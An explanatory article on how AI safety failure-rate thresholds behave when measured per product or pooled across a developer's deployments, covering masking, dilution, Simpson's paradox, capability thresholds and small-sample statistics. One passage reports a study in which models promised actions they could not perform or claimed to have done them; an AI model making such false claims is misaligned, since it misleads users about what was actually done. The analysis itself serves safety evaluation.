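# Measuring AI Safety Thresholds per Product or Across a Developer's Pooled Deployments

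## What does it mean to measure a safety threshold per product or across a whole company?

A safety threshold is the highest rate or number of a defined failure that a rule or policy allows. Regulators set such limits for aircraft and nuclear plants, and governments and companies now discuss them for artificial intelligence (AI). To apply a threshold, someone has to choose which uses to include when counting failures. This choice may hardly matter for a company with one product, but if a company has several, the same month's record can pass or fail depending on whether the evaluator counts failures across all the products or for each one separately.

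Suppose a developer runs three products: a general assistant, a coding tool, and a companion app that people use for company and emotional support. The threshold is 1 failure per 10,000 conversations. The numbers are invented and cover one month.

| Product | Conversations | Failures | Failures per 10,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 9,000,000 | 450 | 0.5 | passes |
| Coding tool | 900,000 | 18 | 0.2 | passes |
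| Companion app | 100,000 | 200 | 20 | fails |
| All three together | 10,000,000 | 668 | 0.67 | passes |

Across the whole company, there are 668 failures in 10,000,000 conversations, or 0.67 per 10,000. The developer passes because this is about a third below the threshold of 1 per 10,000. But the companion app has 20 failures per 10,000 conversations, twenty times the threshold. It accounts for 1% of the conversations and 30% of the failures.

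Both figures are correct. The 0.67 is the chance of failure in a conversation picked at random from everything the developer runs, which is relevant to a government concerned with total harm. The 20 is the chance of failure in a conversation on the companion app, and other people's safe coding sessions do not lower that risk for the app's users.

### The terms

The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model and puts it to use, such as OpenAI. The *model* is the trained system, such as GPT-5. A *deployment* is a model used in a particular setting, with its own users, safeguards and instructions. The phone version of the companion app, with an age check and an instruction to behave like a friend, would be one deployment, and a web version without the age check would be another. Together they form a *product line*, a group of deployments the developer offers under one name for one kind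 of use. The example has three product lines, or products for short.

A *failure* is the event that the threshold limits, such as a conversation in which the system encourages self-harm. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for failure, measured in conversations in the example and in miles for a self-driving car. The *rate* is failures divided by exposure, so the companion app's 200 failures in 100,000 conversations give a rate of 20 per 10,000. The *pooled rate* is all failures divided by all exposure across products, or 0.67 per 10,000 in the example. The *unit of measurement* is the set of deployments over which the evaluator counts failures and compares them with the threshold, which could be the companion app alone or everything the developer runs.

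A *stratum* (plural *strata*) is one of the non-overlapping parts into which an evaluator divides deployments for measurement. The strata can be the three products, age groups or subjects of conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared subjects across 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a user comes away with distorted beliefs or hands moral judgments or personal decisions over to the AI. This potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The study measured potential for harm rather than actual harm, but it shows how far rates can differ between strata, in this case within a single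 product.

The question arises for AI because one model can serve many products with different users and safeguards. *Empty Commitments* (2026) reports an experiment on four models that counted a response as a failure if it promised something the system had no means of doing, or claimed to have done it already. Without tools, 45.9% of responses failed, compared with 14.8% when the same models had a scheduler and 23.7% when they had a ticket system. These rates depend heavily on the choice of test requests (on one subset, only about one response in four failed without tools), so they do not predict failure rates in ordinary use, but they show that a model's failure rate depends on its setting. Developers also vary the setting on purpose. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features of its model Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's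 most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government.

### Four choices behind one number

A rule of "no more than 1 failure per 10,000 conversations" specifies the denominator but not what counts as a failure, which deployments to include in the rate, or what the consequences of a breach apply to. People often treat these choices as one, so a dispute about the definition of failure can look like a dispute about which products to include.

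A measured failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), language models repeatedly answered the same 90 prompts, giving 9,000 responses each. GPT-OSS produced gibberish at a rate of 6.10%, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse at a rate of 14.14%. Counting gibberish as a safety failure would therefore raise GPT-OSS's failure rate substantially but barely change Gemma's. Definitions can also differ on whether harm must occur. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs of actual distortion in 0.048%. They think the second figure is probably an underestimate because users seldom return to report what happened.

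Whether a product meets a threshold can also depend on how severe its failures are. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) proposes a "failure budget" for each use of a model, in which a critical failure counts as three failures, a high-severity one as two, a medium one as one and a low one as half. The budget for customer-facing uses is 5 weighted failures per 1,000 requests. If each conversation counts as one request, the companion app's 200 failures come to 2 per 1,000 if all are medium, which is within the budget, and 6 per 1,000 if all are critical, which exceeds it. The weights and budgets are one independent researcher's proposal, but any severity scale would have this effect.

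Whether a product meets a safety threshold can depend on whether failures are counted per user or per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in around 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. These figures describe the state of users, not mistakes by the model, but failure rates would also depend on the denominator. Under a hypothetical limit of 5 per 10,000, the figure per user (7) would be too high and the figure per message (1) would be well within the limit. The numerator may also change with the denominator. For suicide, OpenAI counted users with explicit indicators of planning or intent (0.15%) but messages with explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent (0.05%), so the denominator alone does not explain the gap between the two percentages.

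Older safety rules include a denominator in the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

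Choosing a denominator does not settle whether to compute the rate per product or across the company. The companion app and the whole company both have a rate per conversation, and the two differ by a factor of thirty. Bajaj argues for measuring each use case separately, because a credit-decision system and an internal search assistant may run on the same model and still carry quite different risks. Bajaj allows the credit system 1 weighted failure per 1,000 requests and internal search 20. Products measured separately can have different thresholds, so a developer could defend a looser limit for a harmless product while accepting a tight one for the companion app.

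The unit of measurement also determines what a pass means. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that deployment conditions define the population to which a safety claim applies, and that any conclusion beyond those conditions needs further evidence. By that reasoning, the 0.67 supports a claim about this developer's mix of conversations this month, but not about the companion app on its own or about next month's mix if the app grows.

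The consequence of crossing a threshold need not fall on the unit that the evaluator measured. After a product-by-product test, a regulator could order the developer to withdraw only the companion app. It could also fine the whole company for the app's rate, which would give senior managers a reason to care about a product with 1% of the traffic. Withdrawal is harder to apply after a pooled test. If the pooled rate had been 1.2, that number would not have shown which product to withdraw. Koessler and colleagues mention two milder consequences, notifying the board or the regulator and doing an extra round of in-depth testing. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Most agreed that a company should disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but there was no agreement on what else it should do.

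### Rates and counts

A threshold can also cap the number of failures, whatever the exposure. The two forms are connected by a simple product, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* writes as

expected failures = *Q* × *p*,

where *Q* is the number of queries and *p* the probability of failure in each. A low rate at high volume can therefore still mean many failures. Sharma and colleagues make the conversion for their 0.076%: a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort reality. Even a chatbot exactly at the example's threshold of 1 per 10,000 would, at that volume, produce 10,000 failures a day and comply.

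Pooling can make a rate threshold easier to meet but a count threshold harder. If the threshold in the example were a cap of 500 failures a month, the company as a whole would fail, with 668, while each product alone would pass, with 450, 18 and 200. A pooled rate is an average weighted by exposure, so it is never higher than the worst product's rate, whereas a pooled count is a sum, so it is never lower than the largest product's count. A developer that wanted an easy test would therefore ask for pooling under a rate threshold and, if each product received the full cap, for separate measurement under a count threshold.

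Neither a count nor a rate is better for every purpose. A count alone is weak evidence of how safe a system is because, as Lin and colleagues point out for automated driving, a system that covers more miles has more opportunities to crash. The crash reports that US regulators collect from operators of automated vehicles are useful for spotting incidents, but without mileage they can't be used to determine which system is safer. A rate accounts for exposure but is harder for outsiders to check, because the operator often holds the only complete record of that exposure. An outside body that learns of 200 failures through complaints knows that at least that many occurred, and can compare that minimum with a cap on failures. To check a rate, it also needs the total of 100,000 conversations, and it may have to rely on the developer for that number.

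### Thresholds on what a model can do

Most of the thresholds that AI companies have published are instead *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that trigger extra safety measures when a model has them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that use it. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines the "Critical" level in cybersecurity without a failure rate or a denominator. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal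 alone.

Pooling, as in the three-product example, does not apply to such a test, because nine million harmless conversations with an assistant do not reduce a model's ability to break into a power grid. The evaluator may still compute a success rate over repeated attempts, but those attempts are set up to test what the model can do, and the denominator excludes ordinary traffic.

Choosing what to measure also means deciding which version of the model to test and with what tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, described what the model can do "with the right tools and access". A deployment without those tools might not have shown the ability. Someone must also decide which deployments need the extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the capability threshold to the model but assesses the likelihood of severe harm in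 the context of deployment, taking safeguards into account, so one finding about the model can lead to several findings about its deployments.

The term "capability threshold" causes some confusion because people define it differently. Schuett and colleagues defined it for their survey in terms of both capabilities and adequate safety measures, and noted that others use it for capabilities alone. It is natural to assess the model if the threshold covers only capabilities. If the threshold also includes safety measures, the result can vary between deployments because their safety measures differ.

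A threshold on a failure rate also differs from what Koessler and colleagues call a *risk threshold*, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A failure rate is easier to obtain than a risk estimate because it is based on events that have already happened. This also limits its use. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, the monthly record may show zero failures until it happens, whether the evaluator measures each product separately or pools them.

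## How can a company pass a threshold that one of its products fails?

Masking occurs when the pooled rate is under the threshold but at least one product's rate is over it. In the three-product example, this happens because the pooled rate weights each product by its exposure, and the companion app has only 1% of the conversations. How high a product's failure rate can go before the whole company fails depends on the product's share of the exposure and the failure rate of the other products. The calculations below assume that all rates are known exactly.

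### The pooled rate as a weighted average

Call the total number of conversations *N*. Product *k* has *N*ₖ of them and fails at the rate *r*ₖ, so it has *r*ₖ*N*ₖ failures. The pooled rate *R* is all failures divided by all conversations:

*R* = (*r*₁*N*₁ + *r*₂*N*₂ + *r*₃*N*₃) / *N*

If *w*ₖ = *N*ₖ/*N* is the product's share of the conversations, this becomes

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃,

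or *R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ for any number of products. With the rates per 10,000 from the example:

*R* = 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.450 + 0.018 + 0.200 = 0.668

The companion app contributes 0.200 of the 0.668, or 30%. Its rate is forty times the assistant's, but the assistant has ninety times as many conversations, so it contributes more than twice as much to the total.

The company passes because the pooled rate weights each product by its exposure. If each product counted equally, the average would be (0.5 + 0.2 + 20)/3 = 6.9 per 10,000, and the company would fail by a wide margin. But the main reason to compute a pooled rate is to find the chance of failure in a randomly chosen conversation, and an equally weighted average doesn't measure that.

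### How high one product's rate can go

To find the limit for one product, treat everything else as a single block. The product has share *w* and rate *r*, and the block has share 1 − *w* and rate *r*₀. The company passes a threshold *T* as long as

*w* *r* + (1 − *w*) *r*₀ ≤ *T*.

Solving for *r* gives the highest rate the product can reach before the pooled rate fails:

*r*ₘₐₓ = (*T* − (1 − *w*) *r*₀) / *w*

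In the example, the assistant and the coding tool together have 468 failures in 9,900,000 conversations, so *r*₀ is 0.473 per 10,000. For the companion app, *r*ₘₐₓ is (1 − 0.99 × 0.473)/0.01, or about 53 per 10,000. Counting failures gives the same answer, because the threshold allows 1,000 failures in 10,000,000 conversations and the other two products account for 468, which leaves 532 for the app's 100,000 conversations. The app's rate could therefore rise from 20 to about 53 per 10,000, or 53 times the threshold, and the company would still pass.

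The table gives this limit for products of different sizes, first when the company's other products have the same combined rate as in the example, and then when their combined rate is much closer to the threshold.

| Product's share of conversations | Highest rate per 10,000 if the rest is at 0.473 | Highest rate per 10,000 if the rest is at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
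| 1% | 53 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 528 | 101 |

With the rest of the company's conversations at 0.473, the product's limit rises roughly tenfold each time the product's share of conversations falls to a tenth. With the rest at 0.9, the limit rises about sixfold as the share falls from 10% to 1%, and about ninefold as it falls from 1% to 0.1%. A product with 500 of the 10,000,000 conversations could fail in every one of them and the company would still pass.

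The limit also rises when the developer's other products get safer. Suppose the developer halves the assistant's failures from 450 to 225. The allowance left for the companion app grows from 532 failures to 757, or about 76 per 10,000. The improvement prevents 225 failures in the assistant, but the pooled threshold then allows 225 more in the companion app.

### Dilution

Dilution lowers a pooled failure rate by adding low-risk exposure, without preventing any failures. The companion app alone has 200 failures in 100,000 conversations, which exceeds a limit of 1 per 10,000. If the developer pooled these with 1,900,000 conversations without failures, the rate would be 200 in 2,000,000, which meets the limit. In general, *F* failures meet a threshold *T* once the total exposure reaches *F*/*T*.

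The other product must have enough conversations to bring the combined failure rate below the threshold. Combining the app with the coding tool gives 218 failures in 1,000,000 conversations, or 2.2 per 10,000, which still fails. Combining it with the assistant gives 650 in 9,100,000, or 0.71 per 10,000, which passes.

Adding conversations lowers the pooled rate even if some of them fail, as long as their failure rate is below the current pooled rate. If the developer launched a second coding tool with 900,000 conversations and 18 failures, the company's total failures would rise from 668 to 686, but its pooled rate would fall from 0.67 to 0.63. Someone who saw only the rate might think the company had become safer, although no existing user faces a lower risk and there are 18 more failures. A developer could do this on purpose, but the ordinary growth of a safe product has the same effect.

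### Changes of mix and Simpson's paradox

Masking can occur in a single month, because it involves only one set of rates and a fixed threshold. Comparing two months or two companies raises a different problem. The pooled rates may differ because the products have different shares of the traffic, even if each product is equally safe in both cases.

Suppose the developer reduces every product's failure rate by 10% in the same month that the companion app grows from 100,000 conversations to 300,000.

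| Product | Conversations before | Failures per 10,000 before | Conversations after | Failures per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 9,000,000 | 0.5 | 9,000,000 | 0.45 |
| Coding tool | 900,000 | 0.2 | 900,000 | 0.18 |
| Companion app | 100,000 | 20 | 300,000 | 18 |
| All three together | 10,000,000 | 0.67 | 10,200,000 | 0.94 |

Every product is safer, but the pooled rate has risen by about 40%. At the old rates, the app's growth would have raised it from 0.67 to 1.05, above the threshold. The 10% improvement brought it down to 0.94. An evaluator can isolate the effect of the safety work by applying the new rates to the old shares, which gives 0.60. That figure is better for judging whether the safeguards improved, while 0.94 is better for judging how often the company's conversations now fail. The number of failures rose from 668 to about 961.

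This is a case of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* describes it as an association between two variables that is reversed in every subpopulation. In its example, treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among men alone and among women alone. In the developer's case, the two variables are the month and the failure rate, and the subpopulations are the products.

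The paradox can also affect comparisons between companies. A rival might have 9,000,000 assistant conversations at 0.6 failures per 10,000, 900,000 coding conversations at 0.3, and 10,000 companion conversations at 25. The rival is worse in all three products, but its pooled rate is 0.60 and the first developer's is 0.67. A regulator that compared pooled rates would rank the rival as safer because a smaller share of its conversations comes from high-risk products.

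Masking can happen without such a reversal. In the first month, before anything has changed, the companion app fails and the company passes. A change of mix doesn't always produce a reversal either. If the app had grown while every product's rate stayed the same, the pooled rate would have risen without any product's rate falling. Dilution is a change of mix towards safer uses. The app's growth changes the mix in the other direction and makes masking less likely, because a larger app has more weight in the pooled rate.

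### What a guarantee about the average covers

A developer might also use statistical methods to certify, with a stated confidence, that a system's error rate will stay below a chosen limit. Such a certificate is stronger evidence than an error rate measured over one month, but if it covers only the average across products, one product can still exceed the limit.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) studies software that silences false alarms in intensive care. The alarms warn of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially life-threatening heart rhythm. Experts had judged 71% of the dataset's 5,037 alarms, from three US hospitals, to be false. The software keeps each alarm, silences it or leaves it for a person to review. A failure is a genuine alarm that the software silences, and the exposure is the number of silenced alarms. With a budget of 5%, at most 5% of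 the silenced alarms may be genuine.

To certify a policy, Syed and Yasaei tested many cut-offs on labelled alarms. They accepted a cut-off only if a cautious upper estimate of its error rate was below 5%, and chose the accepted one that silenced the most false alarms. This gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is within the 5% budget, if the alarms are independent draws from the same source. They then checked the policy on other alarms and ran the whole procedure with three random seeds, which change the random choices made in training. The overall error rate met the budget with every seed.

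The error rate was higher for alarms without a usable pulse signal, such as a blood-pressure recording, which made up 6% of the evaluations. With the three seeds combined, 16 of the 213 alarms that the software silenced in this group were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all the signals were present. The group's error rates for the individual seeds were 4.8%, 9.2% and 8.0%, so it exceeded the budget in two of the three.

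The evidence for the size of this gap is thin. The same alarms recur across the seeds, so the 213 are not independent cases. Even for the worst seed, the 95% interval (3.8% to 18.1%) includes the 5% budget. The direction is more consistent, since the stratum had the higher error rate with all three seeds at both the 5% budget and a looser 10% budget, and it exceeded the 10% limit every time. All of these results come from one dataset, and nobody has tested the software at the bedside.

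Syed and Yasaei point out that the guarantee worked as specified, since it covered only the average. The masking formula shows how weakly a limit on the average constrains the rate in a small stratum. The stratum's weight is its share of silenced alarms, 213 of 6,346 or 3.4%, rather than its 6% share of all alarms. (The total excludes two very small groups that lacked a second heart signal.) A 5% limit allows 317 genuine alarms among the 6,346 silenced. Alarms with complete signals account for 180 of those, so the other 137 could all have come from the stratum. That means 64% of the stratum's silenced alarms could have been genuine without the overall rate exceeding 5%.

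Without any information about the other strata, the bound is weaker still. If the rest had no failures at all, *r*₀ would be zero and the formula would reduce to

*r*ₘₐₓ = *T* / *w*.

A guarantee about the average implies only that a stratum's failure rate is at most *T*/*w*, where *T* is the threshold and *w* is the stratum's share of cases. If the share is smaller than the threshold, *T*/*w* is greater than 1 and every case in the stratum could fail without breaking the guarantee. This is true of the alarms without a pulse signal, whose share is 3.4% under a budget of 5%. With a threshold of 1 per 10,000, it is true of any product with less than 0.01% of the conversations.

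In the stratum, 7.5% of silenced alarms were genuine. This doesn't show that a genuine alarm is more likely to be silenced when the pulse signal is missing, which a patient might care about more. Showing that would require knowing what proportion of all genuine alarms in the stratum were silenced.

*CHOIR* (2026) reports a much larger gap in predictions of how badly a crash injures people. Its method gives a set of severity categories that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. When a single cut-off applied to everyone, the sets contained the reported severity for 94.7% of baseline drivers, but for only 37.4% to 62.4% of people in the strata defined by safety factors, which include motorcyclists and unrestrained drivers. The cut-off suited the 82% of the population who were uninjured and produced sets that were too small for people with severe injuries.

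Correcting this made the predictions less precise. The average prediction set grew from 2.64 categories to 4.22 for motorcyclists and from 2.62 to 4.58 for the unrestrained group. The original sets were smaller because they often left out the right answer.

### Average scores that hide difficult cases

Averages can hide weak spots within a single product too. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares overall scores with scores on difficult images. It uses the results of seven algorithms from a 2019 competition whose task was to outline each surgical instrument in a video. The algorithms were tested on 2,231 frames from ten colon operations and scored with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much an algorithm's outline overlaps with the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

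For each algorithm, they calculated the median score over all frames and then over frames with a particular difficulty, such as smoke or motion. Scores dropped most in the 260 frames where instruments crossed each other, about 12% of the total. Across the algorithms, the median score in those frames was 0.34 lower than the overall one, a serious loss on a scale from 0 to 1, and for one algorithm it was 0.52 lower. Smoke and motion caused smaller drops.

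One frame can contain both smoke and crossing instruments, so these groups of frames are not strata in the strict sense, and the drops can't be added up or combined into the overall score. The results also use medians, while the masking formula uses means, which fall further as the bad cases get worse. A median doesn't change when a frame already in the bottom half scores even lower, so it can hide even more than a mean.

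The same paper shows how much can depend on the method of averaging. For a simpler task with ten algorithms, Reinke and colleagues kept every score the same and changed only how they combined the scores, for instance by video or by phase of the operation instead of by frame. The winner changed in 80% of the alternative rankings. The choice of unit mattered even though they used the 5th percentile of the scores to reflect poor performance.

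An overall score can also look moderate when a system usually fails at one kind of task. *BoardSafety* (2026) tested whether language models could judge the safety of operations on development boards, the small circuit boards people use to build electronics. The model Gemma-3-12B was right in 69% of cases overall and in 86% of those where the operation was well within the board's limits. But when the description left out information needed to judge safety, none of the six models tested was right in more than 19.5% of cases. They tended to give a definite verdict instead of declining to judge.

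A list of categories helps only if someone has thought of the right ones. Another approach is to look at the worst cases, whatever they turn out to be. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, did this for eleven language models and 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of which were also among the eleven, judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, on scales from 0 to 1. If *h*ᵢ is the score for one of these four kinds of harm, the combined risk of an answer is, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite,

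*L* = −Σ log(1 − *h*ᵢ).

*L* is zero for an answer with no harm and rises steeply as any of the scores approaches 1. The paper measures the tail, or worst part of the distribution, with conditional value at risk at 95% (CVaR₉₅). This is the average of *L* over a model's worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of the 901.

The paper's detailed results give little support for its summary's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Among the safer models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the closest averages (0.463 and 0.449), and their tail values (3.50 and 3.78) differ by 8%. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, although the paper presents them as a pair whose order changes when the tail is considered. Ranking all eleven models by the tail instead of the average swaps only one pair of neighbours. On this evidence,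 the average would have been nearly as good as the tail for choosing between the models.

The results do show that risk is concentrated within each model, most of all in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored as the safest of the eleven. It has an average of 0.158 and a tail value of 1.689, so the worst 5% of prompts account for about half of its total risk score. For Llama 3.1 405B, the riskiest model, they account for about a fifth. These scores, which language models gave on a fixed set of prompts, don't measure rates of harm in use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three judges.

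Part of any such gap is unavoidable, because the worst 5% of answers always score worse than the average unless all the scores are equal. Choosing them after scoring also picks out some answers that were bad by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when many models fail on the same item. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), 34 models answered medical questions without supporting documents. The average rate of high-risk errors per question was 12.0%, but it ranged from 52.9% to 97.1% on the fifteen worst questions. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error.

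A tail measure would add nothing to the three-product example, because each conversation either fails or doesn't. The worst 5% of the 10,000,000 conversations are 500,000 conversations that include all 668 failures, a rate of 13.4 per 10,000. That is twenty times the pooled rate, and it would be the same if the failures were spread evenly across the products. To find concentrated risk with a tail measure, an evaluator needs graded scores or repeated tests of the same prompt. An evaluator who has only failure counts has to divide the conversations into strata.

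### When pooling hides little

Masking requires a product above the threshold and enough exposure in safer products to keep the pooled rate from exceeding it. It cannot occur if all products have the same failure rate, because the pooled rate then equals that rate. It also cannot occur if the other products' combined failure rate is at or above the threshold, because adding a product that exceeds the threshold would push the pooled rate above it.

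The pooled rate is never higher than the worst product's rate. If the same threshold applies to the company and to each product, the company can therefore fail only when at least one product does. A product can still fail when the company passes.

A pooled pass still puts a tight limit on a large product's failure rate. If the company passes, a product with a share *w* of the conversations can't have a failure rate above *T*/*w*. The assistant has 90% of the conversations, so its limit is 1.11 failures per 10,000, which is 11% above the threshold. The companion app has 1%, so its limit is 100 per 10,000.

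A dangerous product that keeps growing will eventually raise the average failure rate enough for the company to fail. If the companion app stayed at 20 failures per 10,000 conversations and the other products didn't change, this would happen when the app reached about 275,000 conversations a month, or 2.7% of the total. By then the app would have about 550 failures a month instead of 200.

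## What does testing each product separately cost in missed failures and false alarms?

The calculations so far treated every failure rate as exact. In practice, an evaluator estimates each rate from a sample of conversations, and chance affects the estimate more when the sample is smaller. Testing each product separately splits the company's conversations into smaller samples, which makes it easier to miss a product that exceeds the threshold. It also requires more tests, which creates more chances of a false alarm about a product that meets the threshold. A test's *statistical power* is the probability that it detects an excess of a given size.

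### The burden of proof

An evaluator can presume that a product is safe and look for proof that it exceeds the threshold, or presume that it is unsafe and ask for proof that it doesn't. A small sample often proves neither, so the presumption decides the result. Having little data therefore helps the developer if the regulator has to prove a violation, but hurts the developer if it has to prove safety itself. Mayo (1985) notes that the question of what "no proof of unsafety" meant came up in drug reviews by a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The phrase would also apply to a product with no failures in only ten conversations.

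The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses both tests for groundwater near waste sites. EPA's *Unified Guidance* (2009) counts a violation as proven only if a lower confidence limit, a cautiously low estimate of the pollution, is above the standard. During a clean-up the burden of proof reverses, and an upper confidence limit has to be below the standard. In one example, the standard is 7 parts per billion and four samples from a well average 4.52. At 95% confidence the lower limit is 2.05, so a violation isn't proven. The same method gives an upper limit of 6.99, just low enough to prove that the well is clean. At 99% confidence the upper limit would be about 9.3, and the same samples would prove neither a violation nor that the well is clean.

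The table below applies both tests to the threshold of 1 failure per 10,000 conversations. It uses the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number of failures is μ, the probability of exactly *k* is

*P*(*k*) = μᵏ exp(−μ) / *k*!

A failure count proves a violation if a product exactly at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of producing that many failures or more. It proves compliance if the chance of that many or fewer is at most 5%.

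| Conversations | Expected failures at the threshold | Counts that prove compliance | Counts that prove neither | Counts that prove a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | none | 0 to 2 | 3 or more |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |
| 9,000,000 | 900 | up to about 850 | about 850 to 950 | about 950 or more |

In the three-product example, each product's result is clear. The companion app has 200 failures, and 16 would be enough to prove a violation. The assistant has 450, and even 850 would be few enough to prove compliance. The coding tool has 18, far below the 90 expected at the threshold.

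Smaller products are harder to judge. If a product has two failures in 5,000 conversations, its observed rate is four times the threshold, but the evaluator can't prove a violation. Even zero failures wouldn't be enough to prove compliance.

### The rule of three

For a product without failures, a simple formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain it to surgeons. If each conversation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

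(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch and colleagues applied the formula to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

An evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure to certify a failure rate of 1 per 10,000. A product with 5,000 failure-free conversations has an upper bound of 3/5,000, or 6 per 10,000, on its failure rate, so the evaluator can't certify it. Even if its true failure rate were twice the threshold, it would show no failures in 5,000 conversations 37% of the time. The product could accumulate 30,000 conversations in six months, but they would reflect a single failure rate only if the model and its users stayed much the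 same.

Many safe products would also fail this test. A product whose failure rate is half the threshold has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a failure, and one at a tenth of the threshold has a 74% chance. A test with 255,000 conversations can allow up to 17 failures, and a product at half the threshold would pass it about 90% of the time.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they plan a study. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculates that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases among that many patients, so they added a comparison group.

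The formula also depends on how well the evaluator detects failures. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied, and for how long. If monitoring catches only half of a product's failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*, and certification requires 60,000 conversations with no detected failure. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, so several conversations with the same user may provide less evidence than the same number with different users.

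*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as age groups in a drug trial. But adding up the bounds for many subgroups exaggerates the total risk. Suppose twelve products with 5,000 conversations each have no failures. Each product's bound allows three failures, or 36 in total, while the bound for the pooled 60,000 conversations allows only three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounding pessimism as one of the rule's main shortcomings.

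*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to such bounds more generally, because a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when people use it in later decisions. It recommends combining the data with other knowledge about the risk. For a small product, that knowledge could include the records of similar products, as in partial pooling.

### When a pooled test detects more

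Suppose a company has twelve products with 5,000 conversations each, and every product fails in 2 per 10,000 conversations, which is twice the threshold. The regulator has to prove a violation and accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test.

In a pooled test of all 60,000 conversations, a company exactly at the threshold would have 6 failures on average. It would have 10 or more 8.4% of the time, which is too often for false alarms, and 11 or more 4.3% of the time, so the regulator raises an alarm at 11. A company at twice the threshold would have 12 failures on average and would trigger the alarm 65% of the time.

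A single product at the threshold has an expected 0.5 failures. It would have two or more failures 9.0% of the time and three or more 1.4% of the time, so the alarm has to be set at three. At twice the threshold, the expected number of failures is 1. The probabilities of zero, one and two failures are then 36.8%, 36.8% and 18.4%, which leaves about an 8% chance of three or more.

The chance that at least one of the twelve products raises an alarm is then 1 − 0.92¹², or about 63%. If all twelve are exactly at the threshold, each has a 1.4% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.986¹², or about 16%.

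| Test | Alarm raised at | False alarm if all are at the threshold | Alarm if all are at twice the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 11 failures in total | 4.3% | 65% |
| One product alone | 3 failures | 1.4% | 8% |
| Any of the twelve | 3 failures in one product | 16% | 63% |

The twelve separate tests raise at least one alarm almost as often as the pooled test, but they are nearly four times as likely to raise a false one. They also understate the extent of the problem, flagging one product on average when all twelve exceed the threshold.

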